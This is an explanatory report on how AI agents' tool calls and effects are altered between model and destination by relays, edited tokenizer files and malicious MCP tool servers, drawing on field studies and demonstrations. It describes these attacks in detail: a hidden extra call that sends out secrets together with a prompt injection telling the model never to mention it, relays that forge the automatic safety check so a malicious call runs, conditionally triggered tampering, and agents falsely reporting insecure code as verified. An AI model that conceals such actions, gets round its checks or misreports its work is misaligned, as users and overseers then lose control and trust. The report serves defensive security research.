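# Output tampering in AI agents: how correct emails, database writes and refunds are altered before they take effect

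## From an agent's decision to its effect

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of state over many turns, makes and follows plans, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. The language model itself produces only text, so another program has to read that text and move the money or send the email. Usually several programs, run by several companies, handle this in turn. Output tampering happens when one of those programs, or a person who controls it, changes the agent's output after the model has produced it and before it takes effect.

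A customer tells an online shop's support agent that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up order 1042, checks the shop's policy, and decides to refund $42.00 to the card used for the order, email the customer, and mark the order as refunded in the shop's database. Even if the model makes no mistake in any of this, the customer may receive $4.20, or a stranger may receive $420.00. The email may go to someone else as well, and the database may show a refund on order 1024 instead of 1042.

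### The path of the refund

The refund begins as tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a language model produces one after another. Decoding software turns the numbers back into characters and picks out the part that asks for an action. That part is the tool call, a structured message that gives the name of a tool and the arguments for it. For the refund it might look like this:

```json
{"name": "refund_payment",
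 "arguments": {"order": "1042", "amount": 4200,
               "currency": "USD", "to": "original_card"}}
```

The amount is in cents, so one extra zero makes it $420.00.

The tool call often travels from the model provider to the shop through a relay, a router or gateway that forwards traffic between an agent and one or more providers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use relays to manage access keys, spread requests across models, cut costs, fall back on another model when one fails, and hide the differences between providers behind a single address. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a commercial relay. A custom address made sense for 25 interactive applications, and 23 of those accepted either a custom address or the user's own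 access key. The sample leans towards relays because every application in it already used one, but it includes much of the popular agent software.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a relay normally has access to the prompt, the response and every tool input and output in readable form while it handles a request. Some of the changes it makes are routine, such as converting one provider's message format into another's. Others are malicious. Luo and colleagues cite a test of 428 relays in which nine injected code into responses. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that when several relays handle a request, the final response may show that there is a problem but not which relay caused it.

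The tool call next goes to the agent program, the software around the model that has tool calls carried out. The shop runs this program itself or rents it from a vendor. The program commonly reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic popularised from November 2024. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools. In MCP, the agent program is called the "host". According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host opens a separate connection to each tool server, the program that will perform the call. It then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, much like the message above.

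A human can step in at this point. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) advises agent programs to show users a tool's inputs before sending them. But the screen shows the call as the agent program received it, so a supervisor who sees $420.00 cannot tell that the model asked for $42.00, and can only judge whether $420.00 is a plausible price for a kettle.

The tool server has even less information. Under a design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the server cannot check the amount against the customer's complaint. A remote tool server may also sit behind its own gateway. The protocol's July 2026 revision, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), requires each request to repeat its method and tool name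 in the headers so that gateways can route it without opening the body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. This check detects a gateway that changes the tool name in only one place, but not one that changes it in both places or changes only the amount.

Tool servers seldom hold the money they refund, so in the example the server requests the refund from the shop's e-commerce platform, which instructs a payment processor. The server also passes the email to a sending service, which delivers it to the customer's mail provider, and updates the order through a hosted interface to the database. The payment processor, the mail provider and the database are the destinations, where the output takes effect. Downstream systems then act on what the destinations received. These include the shop's accounts, the customer's bank and perhaps another agent that reorders kettles.

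| Station | Who usually runs it | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | The conversation sent to it | The decision itself |
| Decoding software | Model provider | The model's tokens | The text and the tool call |
| Relay | A reseller, a cloud company or the shop | Requests and responses in full | Both, in either direction |
| Agent program | The shop or its software vendor | The conversation, all calls and all results | Which calls go out, and their arguments |
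| Tool server | The shop or a third party | The calls sent to it | What it asks of the outside service, and the result it returns |
| Outside service | E-commerce platform, email sender, database host | The tool server's request | What it passes on |
| Destination | Payment processor, mail provider, database operator | The request that arrives | What it carries out and records |
| Downstream system | Accounts department, bank, other agents | The destination's record | Its own actions |

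The tool server then returns a result. In MCP, the server fills in both the result's content and its error flag. The agent program passes the result to the model, through the relay again if there is one, and the agent relies on it when telling the customer that the refund has gone through. All the agent's evidence about the refund has therefore come through the same programs that could have altered the refund.

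### What counts as tampering

Luo and colleagues write *c* for the call that the model emits and *c′* for the call that the agent goes on to execute. One more letter covers the rest of the path:

- *c* is the tool call that the model emits;
- *c′* is the tool call that the agent program receives;
- *e* is the effect that the destination carries out.

Output tampering means that *c′* differs from *c*, that *e* differs from what *c′* specifies, or both. If a relay changes the refund from $42.00 to $420.00, *c′* differs from *c*, though every later program may carry out *c′* correctly. If the tool server sends the $42.00 to a different card, *c′* equals *c* but *e* differs from what *c′* specifies.

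An action differs from the model's call if the tool name or an argument value has changed. A relay that puts the currency before the amount changes the bytes of the message but not these values, so it doesn't count. A tool server can also fill in details that the call leaves open. For example, if the model names the order but no amount, refunding the full price doesn't contradict the call. The definition also ignores motive. A faulty program that drops a digit and a thief who adds one both produce a mismatch, although the thief will try harder to hide it.

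The effect *e* must also include everything the call set off. A tool might refund exactly $42.00 but also send a copy of the customer's details elsewhere. In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such side effects. Each task offered an agent three similarly named implementations that returned identical output, one of which also did something forbidden, such as transmitting data or reading an unrelated file. When they shuffled the order, agents ran the bad implementation, and still got correct output, in 27 of the 60 trials in which it was listed first. Agents never ran it when it was listed lower.

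Xu and colleagues also prove that a judge given only the request, the input and the output can do no better than a coin toss at telling a clean run from a compromised one, if the two are equally likely. This is because the judge has the same evidence in both cases. The proof assumes that the two runs' outputs match exactly, which the benchmark enforces but a real attacker may not achieve. A compromised refund tool can easily match the output, though, because that output may be only the line "refund complete".

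Prompt injection differs from output tampering in that an attacker plants text in the model's input, for instance in a customer's email, to make the model itself decide wrongly. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, attribute it to the lack of a reliable separation between data and instructions. They cite EchoLeak, in which a crafted email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak sensitive material without any action by the user. Prompt injection corrupts *c*, but the agent program still receives exactly what the model emitted and the destination carries it out exactly, so comparing *c*, *c′* and *e* reveals no discrepancy. The same is true of an ordinary model error, such as misreading the order and refunding $24.00.

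The same relay can tamper with both input and output. If it edits the customer's message on its way to the model, it has tampered with the input, and the model may then choose a bad *c* because of the altered message. If it edits the model's reply, it has tampered with the output. A tool server that returns a false result also tampers with the input, in this case to the model's next decision. The distinction is therefore between kinds of change, and it matters because the remedies differ. Training a model to resist manipulation affects only what the model emits. Chu makes the general claim that a defence that reads only one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack whose payload lies entirely in another. This is close to true by definition, since Chu assumes that the layers share no data, but it is still a useful reminder that a filter on incoming emails will not detect a zero that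 a relay adds later.

### Hashes, keys and TLS

Cryptography offers several ways to detect a changed message, and they differ in who can make the proof and who can check it.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing 4200 to 42000 in the message produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so if the model provider attached one to the refund call, a relay could change the amount and replace the hash with one that matches. The checker can therefore use a hash on its own to detect accidental changes, but can detect an attacker's changes only if the correct hash arrives by a route the attacker cannot alter.

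A shared-key authentication code is calculated with a secret key, so a relay without the key cannot produce a valid code for $420.00. However, anyone who can check a code can also make one, so if the provider and the shop share a key, a valid code does not show which of them wrote the message. A digital signature solves this problem by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to forge them. A provider could sign *c*, and the agent program could then confirm that *c′* is the same call, regardless of which relays had handled it.

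Agents mostly rely instead on TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS prevents outsiders from reading the traffic between two computers and lets the receiving computer detect any change made in transit. A relay splits the path into two such connections, one from the provider to the relay and one from the relay to the agent program. The relay decrypts the provider's reply, holds the refund call in memory as plain text, and encrypts it again for the agent program. If the amount changes before the call is encrypted again, TLS doesn't detect it, because neither connection has failed and no one has stolen a key. The second connection then protects the false $420.00 in transit. The same thing can happen at the tool server's gateway, at the tool server, and at the outside service.

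Luo and colleagues treat the weakness as a problem of trust, because a relay that the user authorised to read traffic can also change it. They report that providers attach no integrity tag that an agent program could check. For connections to tools, NSA notes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies on transport-layer encryption and does not itself protect message integrity, and recommends adding signatures inside the messages. The changes that the MCP project lists for the July 2026 revision tighten authorisation and make calls easier to trace, but do not include message signatures.

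### The end-to-end argument

The general principle appears in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), which considers where in a computer network to put functions such as error checking. Its main example is moving a file from computer A to computer B undamaged. A program on A reads the file from disk, A's network software splits it into packets, the network carries the packets to B, software on B reassembles them, and B writes the file to its own disk. The disk on A may return bad data, any of the programs may make a copying mistake, the processor or memory may have a temporary fault, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash partway through.

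Saltzer and colleagues propose checking the result at the end, which is simpler than reinforcing every step. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short value that serves as a hash here) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. The transfer counts as done only if the two match. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the dangers, so A would still need the comparison. Checks along the way cannot establish that the file arrived intact, but they make failures rarer and reduce repeated attempts.

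One network at M.I.T. verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The fault corrupted source files of an operating system, whose owners ended up comparing them by hand with old printouts. A refund request sent through a relay is similarly exposed, because TLS protects it on each hop but not inside the relay.

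The paper also argues that delivery receipts are of little use. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed each message it delivered, but this didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the target application can confirm that. For the refund, the target is the payment processor, so a success message from the tool server, which sits between the agent and the processor, doesn't confirm that the refund was made.

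What a check can catch depends largely on where one places the ends, which Saltzer and colleagues admit can take some subtlety. A check that starts at the agent program compares *c′* with *e* and misses whatever the relay did to *c*. One that stops at the tool server misses any change made by the e-commerce platform. To cover the whole path, a check has to compare the call the model emitted with what the payment processor recorded.

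The analogy with file transfer has limits. Saltzer and colleagues worried mainly about faults, and in their example B reports honestly on its own disk. A dishonest tool server could return the answer the shop expects without having done the work. A file and its copy should also be identical, whereas a tool call and a refund are different kinds of thing, so someone has to decide which details must match, including at least the amount, currency, order and card. Finally, A can resend a file when a transfer fails, but a shop that repeats a refund because no confirmation arrived may pay the customer twice. The network cannot prevent this because, as Saltzer and colleagues observed, it treats a request that an application sends twice as two different messages.

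## Tampering before the agent receives the tool call

The refund call passes through decoding software, and often through a relay, before the agent program receives it. In demonstrations, researchers have altered tool calls at both points. They have also found publicly available relays that rewrite tool calls to run an attacker's commands.

### Altered vocabulary files

The decoding software, called a tokenizer, uses a vocabulary file that comes with the model and lists the text for each token number. The model works only with the numbers, and training fixed how it uses each one. If someone edits the text for a number, people and programs read something different, but the model's weights (the values it learned in training) stay the same.

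NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* illustrates this with a file in which 9772 stands for "deny" and 3499 for "allow". Suppose a model decides who may enter a computer system, and an attacker has changed the entry for 9772 to "allow". When the model correctly refuses a stranger, it produces 9772, the tokenizer turns that into "allow", and the access-control program lets the stranger in. The same file also turns text into numbers for the model, so an attacker can corrupt the instructions too. The rule "deny all unauthorized users" can reach the model with the number for "allow" in place of the number for "deny". That would be input tampering, because the model then follows a false rule.

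*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, applied the idea to tool calls. It used Phi-4, a model whose files anyone can download. Each attack changed the text of a single vocabulary entry. One edit altered every web address the model wrote, so that requests went through the attacker's server, which recorded them and passed them on. Another turned a harmless command for listing files into one that deleted a file. The model's reply then described the deletion as a success and gave no sign that the original command was to list files.

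The most serious edit added a second tool call to every call the model made. In the demonstration, the extra call sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. The attacker's server replied with a prompt injection instructing the model never to mention the extra call. The user saw the requested task finish normally.

The attack works on models in three common file formats: SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF. SafeTensors and ONNX models come with the vocabulary in a separate file, so a company that checks only the hash of the weights will find nothing wrong. GGUF stores the vocabulary and weights in the same file, so a company can detect the change by hashing the whole file, provided it has a trustworthy hash to compare the result with.

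The attacker needs control of the model's files to do any of this. NVIDIA describes an attacker who can write to the public repository that supplies the vocabulary, or to the copy stored on the machine that runs the model. An attacker might also change the file while a company is assembling the software it will deploy. A customer who emails the shop has no such access, and neither does a relay that only forwards traffic. A shop that downloads a model and runs it has to protect the files itself, while a shop that uses a hosted model relies on the provider's security. Divyanshu points out that one upload to a public repository can reach everyone who downloads the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, does not rebuild the vocabulary, so models derived from the altered one inherit the edit.

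A vocabulary edit applies wherever the model produces the edited token, in every conversation. An edit that added a zero to one number would inflate some refunds but also corrupt order numbers, dates and prices containing the same token, and the shop would probably notice within a day. An edit that adds something to every tool call, or replaces a word with only one common use, is much harder to spot.

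NVIDIA advises companies to check the vocabulary file while the software is running as well as in storage, because an attacker can redirect the software to a different copy. If the access system logs only text, an investigator will see "allow" and be unable to tell that the model produced the token number for "deny". Logging the token numbers too would reveal the mismatch.

### Relays and the relays behind them

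A relay can tamper more selectively because it can read the whole conversation and alter only the one refund worth changing. The user configures the agent program to send its requests to the relay's address instead of the provider's, so no break-in is needed.

An altered tool call can look normal. A relay can keep the tool's name and the layout of the arguments and replace one value, such as changing an amount from 4200 to 42000. Both are valid numbers, so the call still passes the agent program's format checks. *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, which proposes running relays on attested hardware, notes that an agent cannot tell from the outside whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute. The damage depends on what the agent's tools can reach. A coding agent's tools run commands and install software on the developer's machine with the developer's authority, which is probably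 why most experiments on relays have used coding agents.

Relays also buy access from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the main field study of relays, gives the study's example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its access from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. All of these companies handle the call as plain text. The developer has configured only the reseller's address and cannot see the rest of the chain. If the aggregator changes the model's $42.00 refund to $420.00, the reseller may forward the altered call without knowing it. The reseller's good reputation is therefore poor evidence that the call is unaltered, unless the reseller can also vouch for its suppliers.

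### Relays that rewrote tool calls

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) is the field study of 428 relays that Luo and colleagues cite. Liu and Shou's team bought access to 28 paid relays from Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods) and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free relays from public online communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes the procedure, which was the same for every relay:

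1. The researchers registered an account and obtained an access key.
2. They connected a coding agent to the relay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands can do no damage outside. The agent worked on a random selection of tasks that normally lead to shell commands, software installation and file changes.
3. They executed every tool call that came back and recorded any unexpected network connections, file changes or new processes.
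4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious cases and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers also sent planted credentials through the relays. Some were canary keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which have no legitimate user, so any activity on them shows that someone took them from the traffic. Another was the private key to an Ethereum wallet containing a small sum.

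| What happened | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call came back with an attacker's command or software package in it | 1 | 8 |
| This happened only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone later used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the eight free relays that injected malicious code did so only under certain conditions. One began altering tool calls only after 50 requests. The other altered them only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a project written in the programming language Rust or Go. A developer who sent either relay ten trial requests would probably have seen nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other relays in the sample may also have altered tool calls under conditions their tests never met.

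The 17 relays associated with stolen AWS keys show that people with access to this traffic were willing to exploit it, but not that they tampered with it, since a relay can copy a key and forward the traffic unchanged. The test establishes that a path beginning at a particular relay was unsafe, but because relays can be chained, the culprit could be a supplier further along.

Nine relays out of 428 is 2.1%, but the sample doesn't represent relays in general. Most of it came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source software templates accounted for most of the free relays, and the study left out the services that large companies use and those that require an invitation. One of the 28 paid relays was bad, which shows that paying doesn't guarantee a safe relay, but one case is too few to compare paid relays with free ones.

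Within the sample, the count of nine relays is more likely to be too low than too high. The researchers counted a relay only if it replaced a command or a software package with one that an attacker controlled, so a changed refund amount would not have qualified. Their tasks also involved programming, so a relay that altered only refunds or email addresses would have had nothing to alter. No comparable field measurement exists for the kinds of action in the shop example.

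### Honest relays with a bad supplier

Liu and colleagues also examined how a harmless relay can end up passing traffic to someone malicious. They first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that relay operators visit. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4 and run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether a relay operator or someone else had taken the key.

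They then set up relays with deliberately weak security as decoys. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the decoys occupied 20 domains and 20 internet addresses and received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Some of the intruders connected the decoys to working relay chains, and other people's agents began sending traffic through the decoys. The decoys handled about two billion tokens. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions, from 398 projects or machines, and exposed 99 credentials.

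The researchers could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the user had set Codex to approve tool calls automatically, so an inserted command would have run without anyone seeing it first. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers kept only aggregate data and scrambled identifiers from these sessions.

The 91% figure describes people whose traffic reached a poorly secured relay, and they may well be less cautious than other Codex users. But none of them chose the decoys. An operator somewhere between their first relay and the model had added a free source of access without asking who ran it, and the users had no way to find out.

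### From delivery to execution

An altered call does harm only if the agent program carries it out. Liu and colleagues built their own relay to send altered calls to four agent programs: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They made 1,000 requests per type of attack through each program. Every call in which the relay replaced a command arrived in a valid form, as did 99.6% of those in which it replaced the name of a software package with a similar name. None of the programs checked whether the call matched what the model had produced.

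These percentages measure only delivery, because the test stopped once the program had received a call it could read. A request for human approval or a sandbox might still have prevented the action. In the refund example, if the shop held every refund above $100 for a supervisor, the relay's $420.00 call would reach the agent program in readable form, but the shop would not pay the refund unless the supervisor approved it.

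A later study, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, followed malicious calls through to execution. It tested Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor on three real programming tasks. The study recorded the provider's honest responses, then replayed them to the agent with one malicious call inserted at a random point, so any difference in what the agent did came from that call and not from the model's usual variation. It used 400 malicious calls, written to run harmful code, introduce bugs, leak private data or add untrustworthy software. Each call was tried on all three tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration.

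The agent programs blocked none of the malicious calls in any configuration, whether the relay replaced the model's response, added a call to it, or also rewrote the accompanying explanation to match. This is unsurprising for the most permissive settings, which let the agent run whatever it receives, but the stricter ones failed too. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading files, but it enforces that limit through instructions to the model, which have no effect on a call inserted after the model has answered. Other modes ask a model to review each action before it runs, but the review request went through the same relay, which could tamper with the review as well.

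The study left out modes in which a person approves every step, so it doesn't show that human approval fails. It also used only three tasks, ran each combination once, and counted calls that the program refused, so some calls it let through may not have achieved what an attacker would want. Still, it found that with automatic approval, a call that arrived in valid form generally ran, which the delivery test hadn't shown.

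The users might not have noticed afterwards, either. In a separate comparison with Claude Code and four different models, inserting a malicious call lowered the share of tasks completed by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points. Most agents that could complete the task still did, while also making the malicious call.

### Work that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues tested whether a relay could alter the work itself and still leave the user satisfied with it. Their relay waited for the model's response, changed one field that determined what the agent would do, and used the same model to adjust the surrounding text. The attack therefore came after the model's safety training had had its effect. They tried it on three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) and two open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). They ran the relay themselves, using a widely used open-source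 program called new-api and their own keys.

A harmful change can be as small as one function. In one case, a model was fixing a fault in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The correct code made text from strangers harmless before displaying it on a page. The relay replaced one function with another that displays the text as it is, which would let an attacker plant a script in a page for other visitors' browsers to run. Claude Code applied the edit, the project's tests passed because the framework still worked, and the agent reported that it had verified the fix. This happened with all five models. Luo and colleagues call the outcome "False-Green Verification", after the green mark that testing software shows for a pass.

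They then measured how often this happens. The Django experiment began with 18 real faults, of which 12 allowed the relay to force a suitable edit. Testing five models on each of those 12 faults gave 60 cases. The code failed a security test hidden from the agent and the user in 69.0% of these cases (95% confidence interval 57.6% to 77.4%). Without tampering, it failed in 10.5%, because models sometimes write insecure code on their own.

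The 69.0% includes cases in which the code also failed the ordinary tests, and a developer would presumably have rejected that code. The ordinary tests passed in 51.7% of the tampered cases, compared with about 60% when nobody interfered. Together, the 69.0% and 51.7% figures imply that between 20.7% and 51.7% of the tampered cases passed the ordinary tests but failed the security test, and so could have deceived a developer.

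The second experiment used 100 problems per model from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The relay's change was present in 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests. This figure differs from the Django one mostly because it excludes every solution that failed. As a share of all the problems, including those the model couldn't solve, the figure is 72.6%. The 99.7% is still more useful to a developer who accepts code because it passes its tests, since passing in this experiment gave almost no information about whether someone had altered the code.

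| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Django | Hidden security test failed, out of 60 cases where the relay could force an edit | 69.0% |
| Django | Ordinary tests passed, out of the same cases | 51.7% |
| APPS | Altered behaviour present, out of solutions that passed the public tests | 99.7% |
| APPS | Altered behaviour present, out of all problems | 72.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | Agent redirected, out of all tasks, averaged over five models | 89.1% |

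Agent Security Bench, the last entry in the table, tests agents in ten roles and involves no programming. The relay redirected the agent to the attacker's action in 89.1% of tasks. Direct prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the malicious request into the prompt, succeeded in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable. Prompt injection has to get past a model's training to refuse such requests, while the relay changes the answer after the model has given it. Tampering also requires a position between the model and the agent, whereas prompt injection requires only a way to get text into the model's input.

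The relay's success still depended partly on the model. It succeeded in 61.9% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. When the relay altered the request on its way to the model instead of the response on its way back, it succeeded in 98.9% of tasks on average. On Django, however, altering the request worked less often than altering the response, with a success rate of 55.6%. If a defence protected only responses, a relay could often still succeed by altering requests.

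The AgentDojo benchmark is closer to the shop's work because it includes banking and office software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the relay's chosen action went through in 81.2% of the banking tests and 49.5% of the office tests. Across all five models and 949 test cases, tampering succeeded 72.5% of the time, and the user's own task was still completed 50.3% of the time. Under prompt injection, the user's task was completed only 11.4% of the time. An attack that leaves the user's task undone is likely to attract attention, so tampering was harder to notice than prompt injection, though in about half the cases the unfinished task would have given the user some reason to investigate.

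Luo and colleagues ran these attacks on their own relay. Liu and colleagues caught relays in the field substituting commands and packages, but more crudely. Nobody has yet reported a commercial relay making edits as careful as the one to Django, though relays in the field have the same access. Luo and colleagues argue that the weakness exists even when the operator is honest. They propose a remedy called sign-c, in which the provider signs the parts of a response that determine what the agent does.

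### The LiteLLM incidents

A company can avoid unknown resellers by running its own relay. Many use LiteLLM, the leading open-source relay program, with more than 240 million downloads of its ready-made software image. Two events in 2026 concerned LiteLLM. In the first, attackers stole credentials, and in the second, researchers demonstrated output tampering. Writers on relay security sometimes confuse these two kinds of attack.

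On 24 March 2026 someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a domain unconnected with the company. Users of LiteLLM's official software image were not affected because it fixes the exact version of each component.

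Sources disagree about how the attackers got in. Help Net Security attributes the incident to dependency confusion, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that Liu and colleagues' paper does the same. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private software, and the company's tools fetch the public package by mistake. The organisations that dealt with the incident give a different explanation. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that their build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. Every step of the build shared one environment, which contained the long-lived credentials for publishing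 new releases. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers could then upload anything under LiteLLM's name.

Datadog Security Labs also describes the packages as compromised versions of the real project, not imitations. Dholakia and Jaff present their account as their current understanding, but it agrees with the account from PyPI, which runs the index. Dependency confusion can be ruled out because the victims asked for LiteLLM and received a version of it that attackers had published with stolen credentials.

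LiteLLM and PyPI also disagree about how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure deserves more weight because it holds the records of both the upload and the quarantine. Automated systems may install the same package many times, so the download count may overstate the number of victims.

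PyPI and LiteLLM both describe theft, and neither mentions altered model responses. The malicious code was inside a program that handles prompts and tool calls, so the attackers might have been able to rewrite them. Luo and colleagues also distinguish this incident from the tampering they studied.

In June 2026, the security company Obsidian Security disclosed a demonstration of this tampering. Its *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let an ordinary user of a company's relay become its administrator and run programs on the server. The researchers connected Claude Code to a relay they had captured this way and set Claude Code to a mode in which a model, not the developer, decides whether each action is safe. The developer typed only "hello", and the relay replaced the provider's reply with a tool call of the researchers' choosing. When Claude Code requested a safety check,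 the relay altered that request too, to make the action appear permissible. Claude Code ran the call, which gave the researchers control of the developer's machine, and the relay removed the traces from the next message to the model.

The researchers ran this test on their own equipment, and they do not report that anyone had used the flaws against a real company. The replay experiments had suggested that an automatic safety check gives little protection if its question and answer pass through the relay it is meant to guard against, and this test confirms that on a complete working system. It also shows that even if the relay's owner is honest, an employee with a basic account, or someone who has stolen that employee's key, could have rewritten everyone else's tool calls.

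LiteLLM's developers had received the report in February and finished the repairs in version 1.83.14, released on 25 April. Companies that stopped upgrading there are now exposed to later flaws. One that LiteLLM disclosed in August let any user with an account make the relay send its provider keys to a server they chose. By October, security databases listed eleven advisories for LiteLLM, and only versions from 1.97.0 onwards were free of all these flaws.

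## Tools that do something other than the call they received

A refund can be wrong even when the agent program receives the model's call intact and passes it on unchanged, because the tool server determines what happens next. The server can accept a correct call for $42.00, ask the e-commerce platform to refund $420.00, and report that the customer has received $42.00. A relay would have to forge a call to get the same result.

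### What the agent program can observe

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, divide a tool call into four parts. For the refund they would look like this:

| Part | In the refund example | Who produces it | Can the agent program read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The tool's name, its purpose and the fields it accepts | Tool server | Yes |
| Arguments | Order 1042, 4200 cents, US dollars, original card | Model | Yes |
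| Visible result | "Refunded $42.00" | Tool server | Yes |
| Execution | The requests and changes the tool really makes | Tool server | Not by default |

The arguments are the only part of a tool call that the agent program can read and the server doesn't write. The execution is visible only on the server unless someone sets up separate monitoring, which usually only a company that runs the server itself can do. A server can therefore easily report a false success, such as returning "Refunded $42.00" after refunding ten times that amount or nothing.

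### Hidden code and persuasive descriptions

A tool server with a misleading description can also do harm, even if it carries out every call correctly. Suppose the description says that shop policy requires a double refund for cracked goods. The model requests $84.00 instead of $42.00, and the server refunds that amount. This is prompt injection. It would be output tampering if hidden code in the server changed the refund the model requested.

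Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both in *When MCP Servers Attack*. They examined the components of an MCP server, such as its configuration, start-up code and tools, and identified twelve categories of attack. Three concern tools: misleading descriptions, harmful code and false output. The researchers built a malicious server for each category and tried most of them on Claude Desktop, Cursor and a simple agent program made with the open-source fast-agent framework. They used five models and ran each attack 15 times per combination of program and model.

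Harmful tool code worked in every run, and so did false output, which the models passed on to the user. Misleading descriptions worked in 89.3% of runs on average. With GPT-4o, however, they worked every time in the fast-agent program and never in Cursor. When the researchers gave the fast-agent program Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request), the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. With the other models, misleading descriptions still worked in at least 93.3% of runs despite Cursor's prompt.

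The perfect score for harmful code is unsurprising, since none of the agent programs compared a server's behaviour with its description. The score also comes from a single server, so it doesn't show how varied such attacks might be. It still shows a useful contrast with misleading descriptions. Better instructions or a more sceptical model can sometimes defeat a misleading description, but neither can affect code that runs after the model has made its decision.

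### Tools written to be malicious

Some tools are malicious from the start. According to Zhao and colleagues, more than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available by August 2025, and the community had written most of them. Because the malicious code is present before installation, a reviewer who reads the source then has a fair chance of finding the hidden behaviour. But few companies will read every tool's code by hand, so they rely heavily on automatic scanners.

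*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a large collection of malicious tools built for testing. The researchers chose 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing credentials, deleting files, adding false records to an agent's memory and responding very slowly. Coding models wrote 100 tools for each behaviour. A checking program ran every candidate in a test environment and accepted it only if it did the intended harm and differed enough in structure from earlier ones. Despite their safety training, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all produced working malicious tools, at an average cost of 1.3 to 3.3 cents each.

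A second collection contains useful tools with harmful code hidden inside them. The researchers gathered 10,573 real tools from three public directories, added malicious code to 5,727 of them, and kept the other 4,846 as harmless examples. They set up and ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all 130 did both their advertised job and the harm. A shop testing a refund tool like this would see correct refunds and might well adopt it.

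The table below gives the lowest and highest rates of missed harmful tools and false alarms for several scanners. The miss rate varies with the type of harmful behaviour, and the false alarm rate varies with the purpose of the harmless software.

| Scanner | Altered tools missed | Harmless projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs | 98.0–100% | 0% |
| Bandit, which looks for insecure code | 3.4–31.4% | 50.6–82.4% |
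| Cisco MCP Scanner | 9.5–100% | 0–1.9% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 44.8–81.8% | 22.2–47.1% |
| Six scanners together, counting any alarm | 0.5–21.5% | 50.6–82.4% |

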